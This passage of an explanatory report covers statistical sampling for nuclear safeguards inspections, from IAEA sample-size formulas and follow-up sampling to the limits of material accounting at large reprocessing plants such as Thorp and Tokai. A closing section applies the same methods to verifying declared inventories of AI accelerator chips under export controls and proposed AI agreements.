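This is the manual's closer approximation for the sample size, with n and the number of defects swapped. If inspectors find no defects in a sample of 48 from the 360 containers, and β is 5%, the formula gives 20.4 defects, which the manual rounds up to 21. If more than 21 containers were empty, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Twenty-one containers hold 7.9 kg, just under the goal quantity. The clean sample therefore gives good grounds for ruling out the loss of a full significant quantity, but almost that much could still be missing.

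### False alarms among honest items

Inspectors can also find a problem where there is none. With the alarm line at three standard deviations, an honest container has about a 1 in 740 chance of appearing to be short of material. If inspectors measure 48 honest containers and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/740)⁴⁸, or about 6%

For the 470 containers in the uranium plant's feed sample, it would be 47%.

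Sampling 48 items from each of the 1,000 imagined stores would raise an alarm at about 48 of the 50 with a diversion and about 60 of the 950 without one. More than half of the alarms would be false, so an inspectorate that treated each alarm as proof of diversion would accuse more innocent operators than guilty ones.

The manual's limit of four standard deviations, applied in either direction, lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3% for 48 containers and 3% for 470. But an instrument with a 10% error would then detect a 30% loss only 16% of the time, instead of half the time.

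A measurement error shared by many items can cause several false alarms at once, so several failed items can have a single innocent cause. For example, if an item fails when it measures at least three standard deviations below its declared value, and the meter reads one standard deviation too low all day, the chance of at least one false alarm among 48 correctly declared containers rises from 6% to 67%.

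### Checking the failed item

The obvious response to a failed item is to measure it again. If random error caused the alarm, a second reading will almost certainly fall within the limit. A miscalibrated instrument may repeat its error, so it is better to take the second reading with a different one.

Inspectors have to be careful about letting a good reading override a bad one. Suppose a container is missing 30% of its material, the instrument has a 10% error, and each reading has a 50% chance of exceeding the rejection threshold. If the container fails only when two consecutive readings exceed the threshold, the chance of detecting the loss falls to 25%. An instrument with a 1% error would avoid this problem because it would almost always distinguish a 30% loss from a container with nothing missing.

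If the shortage is real, the cause may be an innocent mistake in the operator's records. The manual also tells the IAEA to make sure that its own inspectors haven't caused the apparent mistake by misapplying a procedure. Correcting that record isn't enough, because similar mistakes may remain among the unchecked items.

Patterns in the data can point to a cause. The manual gives an example of 86 measurements of the uranium content of scrap powder, listed in container order. A running total of their deviations from 78% appears to change direction between groups of containers, which might mean the laboratory's measurements had shifted. There was no significant difference at the 5% level in a formal comparison of four groups, but the difference became significant when the manual compared the second group, which has the highest average, with the other three combined.

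That second result is weaker than it looks, because the inspector chose the comparison after seeing the same data. An inspector who tries enough groupings will eventually find a significant difference even in unfalsified records. The pattern justifies asking the laboratory what changed, but it is poor evidence of falsification.

### Estimating the effect of the mistakes

Under the manual's method, inspectors scale up the mistakes found in each stratum to estimate how far mistakes distort the plant's material balance. If they correct the mistakes they find, they multiply the total error found by (N − n)/n to estimate the error remaining in the unchecked items. If one of the 48 powder containers checked were empty, they would estimate that another 312/48 × 0.375 kg, or about 2.4 kg, was missing from the other 312.

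In the manual's uranium plant, inspectors find 16 mistakes in 989 checks, the largest of them 1.5 kg. Scaled up, these mistakes shift the material balance by an estimated 212 kg in the direction that would help a diverter. Two standard deviations on either side of this estimate give a range from 580 kg in that direction to 156 kg in the other. Because the range includes zero and stays well below the goal quantity of 1,500 kg, the manual concludes that the mistakes don't have a large effect.

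A single mistake of 0.228 kg accounts for 72% of the variance of the estimate. Inspectors found it in a stratum where they had checked only 15 of 1,800 items, so they have to multiply it by 119. Checking more items in that stratum would be the best way to narrow the range.

### One empty container in 48

The estimate of 2.4 kg is only a best guess, and the true loss could be much larger. The manual therefore has a second formula for the upper limit, which applies when the sample contains defects. It replaces the hypergeometric distribution with a bell curve. If d₀ is the number of defects found, the steps for a 95% limit are:

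1. Set z = d₀ + 0.5 and x = 1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1).
2. Calculate A = n² + 1.645²nx, B = nz + 0.5 × 1.645²nx and C = z².
3. Calculate p = (B + √(B² − AC))/A, an upper limit on the fraction of items that are defects.
4. Add 0.5 to pN, round down to a whole number and subtract 1.

If inspectors find one defect in a sample of 48 from 360 items, z is 1.5 and x is 0.869. A is then 2,416.9, B is 128.4 and C is 2.25, so p is 0.0967 and pN is 34.8. Rounding down gives an upper limit of 34 defects, including the one already found. An exact calculation gives 32, so the approximation slightly overstates the limit.

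| Empty containers found in 48 | Upper limit for all 360 | Plutonium missing if all of those are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 7.9 kg |
| 1 | 34 | 12.8 kg |
| 2 | 44 | 16.5 kg |

The failed container held only 0.375 kg, but finding it raises the upper limit from just under one significant quantity to well over one, so inspectors can no longer rule out the loss of 8 kg at the 95% level. The limit applies to the number of defects, not to the missing weight, so if the failed container is short by only a few grams and the others are probably similar, 34 defects might amount to very little missing material.

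### Drawing a follow-up sample

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a follow-up sampling plan as an additional plan that inspectors calculate after finding one or more defects in the original sample. How large the second sample should be depends on what the inspectors want to learn from it.

Suppose the inspectors want to show, despite finding one empty container, that fewer than 22 are empty. If they had planned a single sample that allowed one defect, they would need 70 checks for 95% confidence. They have already made 48, so another 22 might seem to be enough.

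A rule that lets the stratum pass if one item fails but a second sample is clean gives a diverter another chance to escape detection. If 22 containers are empty, the first sample contains none of them 3.9% of the time and exactly one 14.1% of the time. If inspectors find one, 22 further checks would miss all the others about 20% of the time. The overall chance of a miss therefore rises from 3.9% to 6.7%. To keep it below 5%, the inspectors need to make 35 further checks instead of 22.

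A clean follow-up sample can show that the problem is probably small. But under the zero-acceptance rule, the first empty container already counts as a detected defect, and the inspectors still need to find out where its plutonium went.

### Who decides whether it matters

The IAEA first treats a failed item as a discrepancy, its term for an inconsistency in the records or between the records and what inspectors observe. According to the IAEA's glossary, discrepancies without a satisfactory explanation may lead to a finding that declared material is unaccountably missing. The IAEA treats a significant difference in the material balance as a possible anomaly, meaning an unusual condition that might result from diversion.

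An anomaly doesn't require a failed item. Denying inspectors access to a place they have a right to visit can also be one.

The inspector on site doesn't decide whether a state has broken its agreement. The decision passes through several stages:

- The IAEA sends the state a statement of each inspection's results, usually within 60 days, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. The statement is preliminary because the evaluation may not be finished.
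- If the state's explanations and the routine inspections don't provide enough information, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, with extra visits or wider access, after consulting the state.
- A group in the safeguards department considers the discrepancy alongside everything else the agency knows about the state and recommends a conclusion. Internal committees review its findings independently.
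- The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which represents member states and can act on possible non-compliance.

Iran's case shows how the last two stages divide the work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the Board asked the Director General to assess, using all available information, whether the agency could verify that Iran had not diverted material. The Director General gave the Board the assessment to consider. In June 2025 the Board made its own determination about Iran's failure to address outstanding safeguards concerns, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

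The IAEA expresses its conclusions about states in words, without a probability. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The EU told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that the latest figure was again 75 and evaluation was continuing for another 63 states.

A detection probability is a property of the sampling plan, so it can't take the place of such a conclusion. Inspectors can calculate it before they leave Vienna, and it is the same whether or not the operator is honest. Two states with identical stores could both get clean results from inspections with a 90% detection probability. If the prior chance of diversion was 1% in one and 20% in the other, the chance after the inspection would be 0.1% in the first and 2.4% in the second.

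The inventory provides no basis for choosing those priors. A prior for a state is partly a judgement about its government's intentions. Publishing a probability of diversion for each country would be hard to reconcile with the IAEA's assurance that it doesn't judge intentions when it maps a state's possible routes to a weapon. Any government that disliked its figure could also dispute the prior.

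## Why sampling falls short in large bulk-handling plants

Finding no discrepancies in a sample of items is good evidence that no material is missing only if the operator's list of items covers all the material. It does in a store of sealed containers, but in a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, much of the plutonium moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Someone could draw some of it off without falsifying the record of any item, so checking a sample of items might not reveal the loss.

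### Between the fuel assembly and the can of powder

Fuel enters a reprocessing plant as assemblies, and the plutonium usually leaves as powder in sealed cans. Inspectors can count, sample and seal both. In between, the operator chops up the fuel, dissolves it in hot nitric acid and separates the plutonium from the uranium and waste. According to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, a diverter would need about 4,000 litres of solution from the tank where the fuel dissolves to get 8 kg of plutonium, but only 30 to 40 litres of the concentrated solution near the end of the process.

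Inspectors can measure the volume and concentration in a tank, but its contents soon flow out, so there is no fixed set of N items to sample. Britain's Thorp plant could have nearly 600 kg of plutonium in process at one time. More than 80% of it might be in tanks that allow direct measurement. That could still leave more than 100 kg, or over 12 significant quantities, in other equipment, where the operator may have to estimate the amount.

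Powder causes a similar problem because it sticks to equipment. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a Japanese mixed-oxide fuel plant where about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator attributed this to powder left in the process equipment. It could measure the residue in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and reported in 1996 that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg.

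If a diverter draws off solution and the operator correctly records the smaller output, the loss appears only in the material unaccounted for (MUF).

### Eight tonnes of plutonium a year

If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a systematic error of 0.5%, the standard deviation of its yearly balance is at least 0.005 × 8,000 = 40 kg. Random errors would add to this.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors raise an alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645 × 40, or about 66 kg. The chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg is

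Φ(8/40 − 1.645), or about 7%

This is the chance of detection even if inspectors measure everything. If they ignored the measurements and raised an alarm at random one year in 20, they would have a 5% chance.

The table shows how the same 0.5% error affects plants of different sizes:

| Plutonium processed per year | Standard deviation of the balance | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss needed for a 90% chance of detection |
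|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 tonnes | 2.5 kg | 94% | 7 kg |
| 1 tonne | 5 kg | 48% | 15 kg |
| 2 tonnes | 10 kg | 20% | 29 kg |
| 8 tonnes | 40 kg | 7% | 117 kg |

For a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, the total error can't exceed 8/(1.645 + 1.282), or about 2.7 kg. In the largest plant, that is 0.034% of the throughput. OTA lists European targets for laboratory accuracy. For the plutonium concentration in a plant's input tank, the target for systematic error is 0.3%, almost nine times the 0.034% limit.

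Inspectors could also lower the alarm threshold. Lyman argues that false alarms have become more acceptable since the attacks of 11 September 2001, as in airport screening. But to detect an 8 kg loss 90% of the time in the 8-tonne plant, inspectors would have to accept a false alarm in 86% of years when no material was diverted. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that operators who face frequent false alarms may start to ignore them or switch off the detection system.

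### The missing 206 kilograms at Tokai

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, which started up in 1977, is much smaller than the 8-tonne plant, but discrepancies there accumulated over many years. According to Lyman, the Japanese government acknowledged in January 2003 that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel sent to it. A few months later, it published a breakdown:

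| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Unexplained | 59 kg |

Lyman questions how the figures could be so precise, since plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure. The estimate of how much plutonium arrived is also uncertain.

The 206 kg was nearly 3% of the roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A systematic error of 1% across all the estimates and measurements would amount to about 70 kg, enough to account for the unexplained 59 kg. But 59 kg is also more than seven significant quantities, and the balance alone can't rule out that someone took one of them.

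### Uranium plants of three sizes

Large uranium plants have the same problem, although they turn their material back into items that inspectors can sample. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) used the INSPECT programs to study model plants that turn low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. The plants processed 200, 400 or 600 tonnes of uranium a year and kept either 34% or 81% of a year's throughput in stock. The goal was a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 (2,500 kg of uranium at the plants' 3% enrichment) within about a year, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

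The study covered eight cases, which differed in where inspectors measured the finished product and how accurately they measured the product and the scrap. Four of the cases gave these chances of detection for plants with the smaller stock:

| Where inspectors measure the product | Inspector's error | 200 tonnes a year | 400 tonnes a year | 600 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fuel assemblies | 1% | 31.8% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
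| Fuel rods | 0.5% | 67.2% | 19.4% | 11.3% |
| Pellets, before loading into rods | 0.1% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| Pellets, with better scrap measurements | 0.05% | 91.5% | 59.1% | 31.8% |

No plant met the 95% goal in any of the eight cases, even in the last row, which assumes measurements that were not yet achievable. In the 600-tonne plant, the operator's own errors gave MUF a standard deviation of about 1,780 kg, which is large compared with a goal quantity of 2,500 kg. With a 0.1% error on the pellets, the larger stock reduced the chance of detection in the 400-tonne plant from 50.1% to 31.7%.

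In the 400- and 600-tonne plants, the diverter's best strategy was to avoid emptying containers or taking a large share from any of them. A large set of crude checks would therefore not detect the diversion. Increasing the number of accurate measurements also helped little. In one case at the 600-tonne plant, cutting them from 144 to 49 lowered the chance of detection only from 28.5% to 25.1%. The work at each plant would have taken between 27% and 61% of the inspection days that safeguards agreements allow, so the limit on inspection days was not the obstacle.

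Mullen and Reardon (1981) reached a similar result for the same type of plant in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*. They found that the inspector's measurement error, the goal quantity and the plant's throughput had the greatest effect on the chance of detection. The intended detection probability, which inspectors use to set sample sizes, was not among them.

### Extra checks at the uranium plants

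Measuring pellets just before the operator loads them into rods is most accurate, but the operator can still change the rods afterwards. Reardon and colleagues therefore recommended additional checks for particular kinds of diversion.

An operator could replace the contents of finished rods with natural or depleted uranium. Each rod holds 2.9 kg, so a diverter who wants 2,500 kg would have to do this to 862 rods. The IAEA formula works well here. For a 95% chance of including at least one of these rods, inspectors need to check 237 a year in the smallest plant and 711 in the largest, or about 20 and 60 on each monthly visit. They could check about four rods an hour with a portable detector. But in plants with the smaller stock, a rod stays in storage for only about 11 days, so many would come and go between monthly visits. Inspectors would have to visit more often to give every rod a chance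 of selection.

A diverter could also mix natural uranium into the plant's feed. In the 200-tonne plant, taking 75 kg of uranium-235 this way over a year would lower the average enrichment from 3.00% to 2.96%, probably too small a change for a detector outside the rod to pick up. If inspectors could open rods for chemical analysis, testing one pellet would reveal the change 64% of the time, assuming a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points and a 5% false-alarm rate. Testing two would raise this to about 88% if the errors were independent.

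Scrap and waste were harder to deal with because they are difficult to measure. Reardon and colleagues recommended recovering scrap promptly, scanning waste barrels and converting waste into a form that inspectors can measure more accurately.

### Miller's criticism

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, on whether IAEA safeguards at bulk-handling plants were effective. His main example was Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, which was to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. According to Lyman, Miller took 1% as the expected measurement uncertainty and calculated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities, for a yearly balance to have a 95% chance of revealing it.

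OTA later calculated 211 kg for a plant of the same capacity. The two figures differ because Miller's implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year and OTA's about 6.4 tonnes. Both figures are about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the balance. With either one, the chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity is only 6% or 7%.

The IAEA had already accepted that it couldn't detect the loss of one significant quantity at such plants. Until 1991, it used a relaxed target for material accounting, which OTA gives as 8 kg or 3.3% of a year's plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. For a plant processing 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that would be 264 kg. The agency dropped this target from its 1991 criteria, which Lyman suggests could have been a way to hide how poorly conventional accounting performed. The standard for measurement uncertainty at reprocessing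 plants was still 1% in 2001.

Miller argued that the IAEA's detection goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards worked, partly because states would also need strict accounting to deter theft by insiders. OTA accepted the arithmetic but argued that judging safeguards by measurement accuracy alone understates their effectiveness, since inspectors also use seals and cameras and check a plant's design. But OTA found the contribution of these measures "very difficult to quantify".

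### More frequent balances

If operators calculate a balance every week, less material passes through the plant between balances, so the errors are smaller in kilograms. The 8-tonne plant processes about 160 kg in each of 50 working weeks, so a 0.5% systematic error is 0.8 kg a week. Miller showed that weekly balances could detect a sudden loss of 8 kg.

The difficulty is measuring the plutonium still in the plant. A full physical inventory takes about a week, so the operator can't do one every week. Near-real-time accountancy instead combines instrument readings with estimates of what is in each part of the process. OTA cites an analysis of Thorp that put the uncertainty in this inventory at about 2 kg, although that figure was a design target.

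Suppose the 8-tonne plant achieved the same accuracy. Each weekly balance depends on an opening and a closing inventory, so its standard deviation would be √(2² + 2² + 0.8²), or about 2.9 kg. To keep the false-alarm rate at about 5% a year, inspectors would have to set the alarm line at about 3.1 standard deviations. They would then have about a 36% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg, five times the chance with a yearly balance. Reaching 90% would require an inventory uncertainty of about 1.2 kg.

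Frequent balances help less against a diverter who takes 160 g a week for 50 weeks, or 8 kg in total. No single balance would reveal the loss, and adding up the weekly balances would again hide it in measurement error, because 50 systematic errors of 0.8 kg in the same direction come to 40 kg.

Inspectors can try to learn the plant's normal pattern of errors and subtract it. This requires a learning period when they are sure nobody is diverting material, and the errors must stay stable afterwards. To have a 90% chance of detecting the 8 kg loss over a year, they would need to know the average weekly error to within about 55 g. The operator could also make the pattern harder to learn by adding and removing material during the learning period.

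The estimates OTA collected show an improvement over yearly balances, but not enough to meet the goal reliably. Some experts thought it might be possible to detect a sudden 8 kg loss at an 800-tonne plant. One study put the limit at about 17 kg for a sudden loss and 24 kg for a gradual one, and another estimated uncertainties of 15 to 30 kg.

A broken pipe at Thorp later leaked 83,400 litres of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak went unnoticed for eight months, until the plant's safeguards department found a discrepancy in March 2005. Lyman points out that the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as fully operational in 2001. The accounting gave the first warning, before any safety alarm, but much too late to meet a goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg within a month.

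### Watching the process and checking the design

Process monitoring gives inspectors live data on solution moving between tanks. They can use it to check that a sample came from the right tank, or to look for a transfer that the operator didn't declare. A diverter who removed 4,000 litres from the dissolving tank would have to replace the liquid or explain the drop in level. Where the solution is more concentrated, removing the same amount of nuclear material would change the volume much less. Having the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a loss. The Thorp leak went unnoticed at first, even though it involved about 80,000 litres.

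Zendel (1989), of the IAEA, proposed in *Safeguarding Automated Bulk Handling Facilities* that instruments in the production line of mixed-oxide plants should measure the flow continuously without an inspector present. Inspectors would then have readings for the whole flow instead of a sample, but a shared calibration error would still affect every reading. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling could make the material harder to access for verification.

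Design verification limits the ways a diverter could remove material. Inspectors compare the plant with its plans during construction, then observe test runs before radioactivity makes parts of it inaccessible. A large reprocessing plant has more than 1,000 pipes and other penetrations through its radiation shielding, and IAEA experts acknowledge that they can't completely rule out hidden features. Inspectors also need the state's cooperation. Kuperman and colleagues describe how Brazil hid large parts of an enrichment plant behind walls and coverings in 2004 to protect commercial secrets, before it reached an agreement with the IAEA.

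Resident inspectors can watch the operator calibrate instruments and take samples, and can investigate an unusual transfer immediately. They also learn how the plant normally behaves. OTA recommends including inspectors who have worked in industrial reprocessing. But resident inspectors can't see inside the pipes, and their presence doesn't remove a systematic error from the measurements. Keeping them on site is also expensive. Kuperman and colleagues report that the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, proposed short-notice random inspections as a cheaper alternative for commercial plants under a future treaty.

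Inspectors can assign a detection probability to frequent balances if they know the measurement errors and specify how the diverter takes the material. For process monitoring, they could test how often they notice a withdrawal of a given size from a particular tank, but the result wouldn't apply to an unknown pipe. They have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a design check will find such a pipe, or that a resident inspector will become suspicious.

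These unmeasured chances would have to be high to make up for the accounts' low chance of detecting a loss. In the 8-tonne plant, a yearly balance misses an 8 kg loss 93% of the time. If the other measures work independently of the balance, they need an 89% chance of detecting the loss to bring the combined chance to 90%. They still need a chance of about 84% if the balances are weekly and the loss is sudden.

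## Sampling an inventory of AI accelerators

AI accelerators (specialised chips used to train or run AI models) can always be counted individually, unlike the plutonium in a reprocessing plant's pipes, and each has its own serial number. If a company or state declared its chips, inspectors could check a random sample from the declaration, as they would from a list of drums.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, and it needs to know whether chips sold to other countries have stayed there. Researchers have also proposed international agreements to limit AI development, under which each state would need evidence that its rivals have no large hidden stock of chips.

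### Lists of chips, existing and proposed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls. Its records show how many chips each buyer has received over time, but not how many are on site today (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). One BIS programme, for pre-approved foreign data centers, required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the programme.

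The same rule requires a licence to send chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The outlet also reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

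A broader scheme is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. A committee version from March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable method. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" need not mean random, so an operator could prepare for each visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice random inspections at fuel plants to prevent such preparation.

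Several proposals would create a proper list to sample from:

- CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner.
- Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners.
- *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) envisages a census of existing chips based on makers' records. It expects high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of them.
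- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have international inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to show that none leave.

### 230 checks for 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 identical chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000. This goal quantity is an assumption, since there is no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity for AI. The diverter has to falsify one record for each missing chip, so d is 1,000. The IAEA formula gives

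100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) = 229.99

or 230 checks. The exact calculation gives 229.

The sample size depends heavily on the goal quantity. If it were 750 chips, the number in the BIS threshold, inspectors would need 307 checks. For 10,000 chips, they would need 24.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses a similar formula to estimate how much work a worldwide scheme would take. Assuming 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed at the time, and a goal quantity of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 inventory items a year, and it also verifies 25,000 seals.

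Baker assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 0.06% of a year's computing time to 230 checks.

Travel may cost more than the checks. If the fleet is in 20 data centers of 5,000 chips each, the formula gives 12 checks per site, or 240 in all. If it is in 250 data centers of 400 chips each, inspectors need only one check per site, but they have to make 250 visits. They can't safely ignore the small sites, because Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread a large training run over many sites, each with a modest number of chips.

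### Why not inspect whole racks?

Operators mount chips in racks, some of which hold 72. At 72 chips per rack, the fleet would fill 1,389 racks. An inspector might prefer to open four racks and check all 288 chips inside, which covers more chips than the random sample and takes much less walking.

If the missing chips were scattered at random, inspecting the four racks would have about a 94% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. But a diverter who knew the plan would empty whole racks. Fourteen racks hold enough to supply 1,000 chips, and four racks chosen at random from 1,389 have only about a 4% chance of including one of those 14.

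The inspector has to look in 211 racks to have a 90% chance of finding an emptied one. Those racks would hold 15,192 chips in total, but checking one chip from each rack is enough to expose this diversion. A random sample of 230 chips falls in about 212 racks, so the inspector does not need to plan how to spread the sample across them.

### Missing chips and convincing replicas

The 230 checks give a 90% chance of detection only if inspectors recognise every defect in the sample. For chips, a gross defect is either an empty slot, which is obvious, or a fake, which inspectors may not recognise.

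In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already gone. An inspector who only read the labels might have passed every replica, however large the sample.

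Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger check is cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip uses a secret key stored inside it to answer a challenge. A replica lacks this key, so the check should detect nearly all fakes. It could fail if someone extracted the key from a real chip and used it elsewhere, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security risk for location checks based on these keys.

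Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but a verbal rating can't be used as q in the formula. If inspectors recognised half of the fakes they checked, and the result of each check were independent of the others, they would need 460 checks instead of 230. If all the fakes were made by one method, which was equally likely to fool inspectors every time or never, no sample could raise the chance of detection above 50%.

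### Working chips that are not as declared

A partial defect could be a working chip of a lower grade than declared. In a nuclear store, a diverter who takes only part of each item must falsify more items to get the same amount, which helps the inspector. This protection is lost with chips, because the diverter removes a whole chip each time and leaves a cheaper one in its place. Diverting 1,000 chips therefore requires only 1,000 false records, however good the substitutes are.

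Inspectors therefore need to check all 230 chips in the sample with a method that can identify a substitute. Attestation can confirm a chip's model if the key is secure. A timed calculation would also work when the difference in speed is large. For example, with a measurement error of 5%, inspectors would almost always recognise a chip that ran 40% slower than declared.

A chip may also be the right model in the right place but have its monitoring disabled. Baker proposes that operators give inspectors access to randomly chosen chips to check for tampering. Inspectors could choose 230 chips today, but they would have no basis for claiming a 90% chance of detection because the check is not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list comparing a scanned chip with its intended design as an unsolved research problem. They expect that states could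 probably get around monitoring built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress.

### Small misstatements across the fleet

Bias defects are harder to hide in a chip inventory than in a store of powder. An operator can't remove 1% of every chip, and a chip's model largely determines how fast it should run. The operator could more easily misstate how much the chips have been used. Leaving 1% of the working hours out of every chip's log would hide as much computing as 1,000 chips could do.

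No single log would look wrong, so inspectors would have to pool the differences between declared and measured use, as with the difference statistic, D. If they measured 230 chips with a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 1%, and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have about a 24% chance of detecting the missing hours. Reducing the systematic error to 0.3% would raise the chance to about 73%.

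Inspectors can avoid sampling chips by metering a whole site's electricity, but they still have to convert energy into computation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues caution in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. A 1% discrepancy is probably far too small for such measurements to detect.

### Checking every chip from a distance

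Inspectors may not need to visit most chips. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, provided the reply came from that chip.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about a study of methods for detecting diverted AI chips. Feldgoise and two colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five categories they reviewed, only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four requirements. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still recommend inspections as a supplement because pings have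 serious limitations.

One limitation is that a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Smugglers could also manipulate the timing, for example by using unusually fast network links to make a distant chip seem close, or by taking control of the servers that send the challenges.

Pings can play the same role as seals in the powder store. Suppose that 95,000 of the 100,000 chips reply correctly and 5,000 are silent because they are spares or in offline data centers. Inspectors could plan for a 90% chance of detection among the silent chips and a 20% chance among the others:

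| Group | Chips | Intended chance of detection | Physical checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 5,000 | 90% | 12 |
| Replied correctly | 95,000 | 20% | 22 |

The total falls from 230 physical checks to 34. But if a diverter can fake replies, the 22 checks have only about a 20% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips from the larger group. Those checks must also use something other than the secret keys, because stolen keys could defeat both methods.

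The industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

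The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. This makes it hard to argue that software tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand a determined government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, suggests on-site audits instead for data centers without an outside connection.

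### When honest records are wrong

Nuclear inspectors treat a single defect as a detection. The same rule could be unworkable for chips, because technicians routinely replace them and registries may not show the changes right away. If 1% of the 100,000 records are wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The rule would then flag an honest operator as often as one who had removed 1,000 chips and whose records were otherwise accurate.

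The 1% is illustrative, but replacements alone could account for much of it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, which found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the larger fleet would need 450 replacements a year. If the operator updated the registry once a year, 230 checks just before the update would have about a 65% chance of finding an outdated record. With weekly updates, the chance would be about 2%.

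Inspectors could instead set an acceptance number, the largest number of wrong records they will tolerate in a sample. If no chips are missing but 1% of records are wrong because of innocent errors, a sample of 230 will contain 2.3 wrong records on average. Accepting up to five cuts the false-alarm rate to about 3%. But if 1,000 chips are also missing, the share of wrong records doubles to 2%, and the chance of finding more than five is only about 31%.

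A larger sample separates the two cases better. With 1,250 checks, inspectors would expect 12.5 wrong records from innocent errors alone and 25 if 1,000 chips were also missing. The number varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in the first case and 4.9 in the second. An acceptance number of 18 gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 91% chance of detection. Tolerating innocent errors therefore makes the sample more than five times as large.

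The plan works only if inspectors know the honest error rate:

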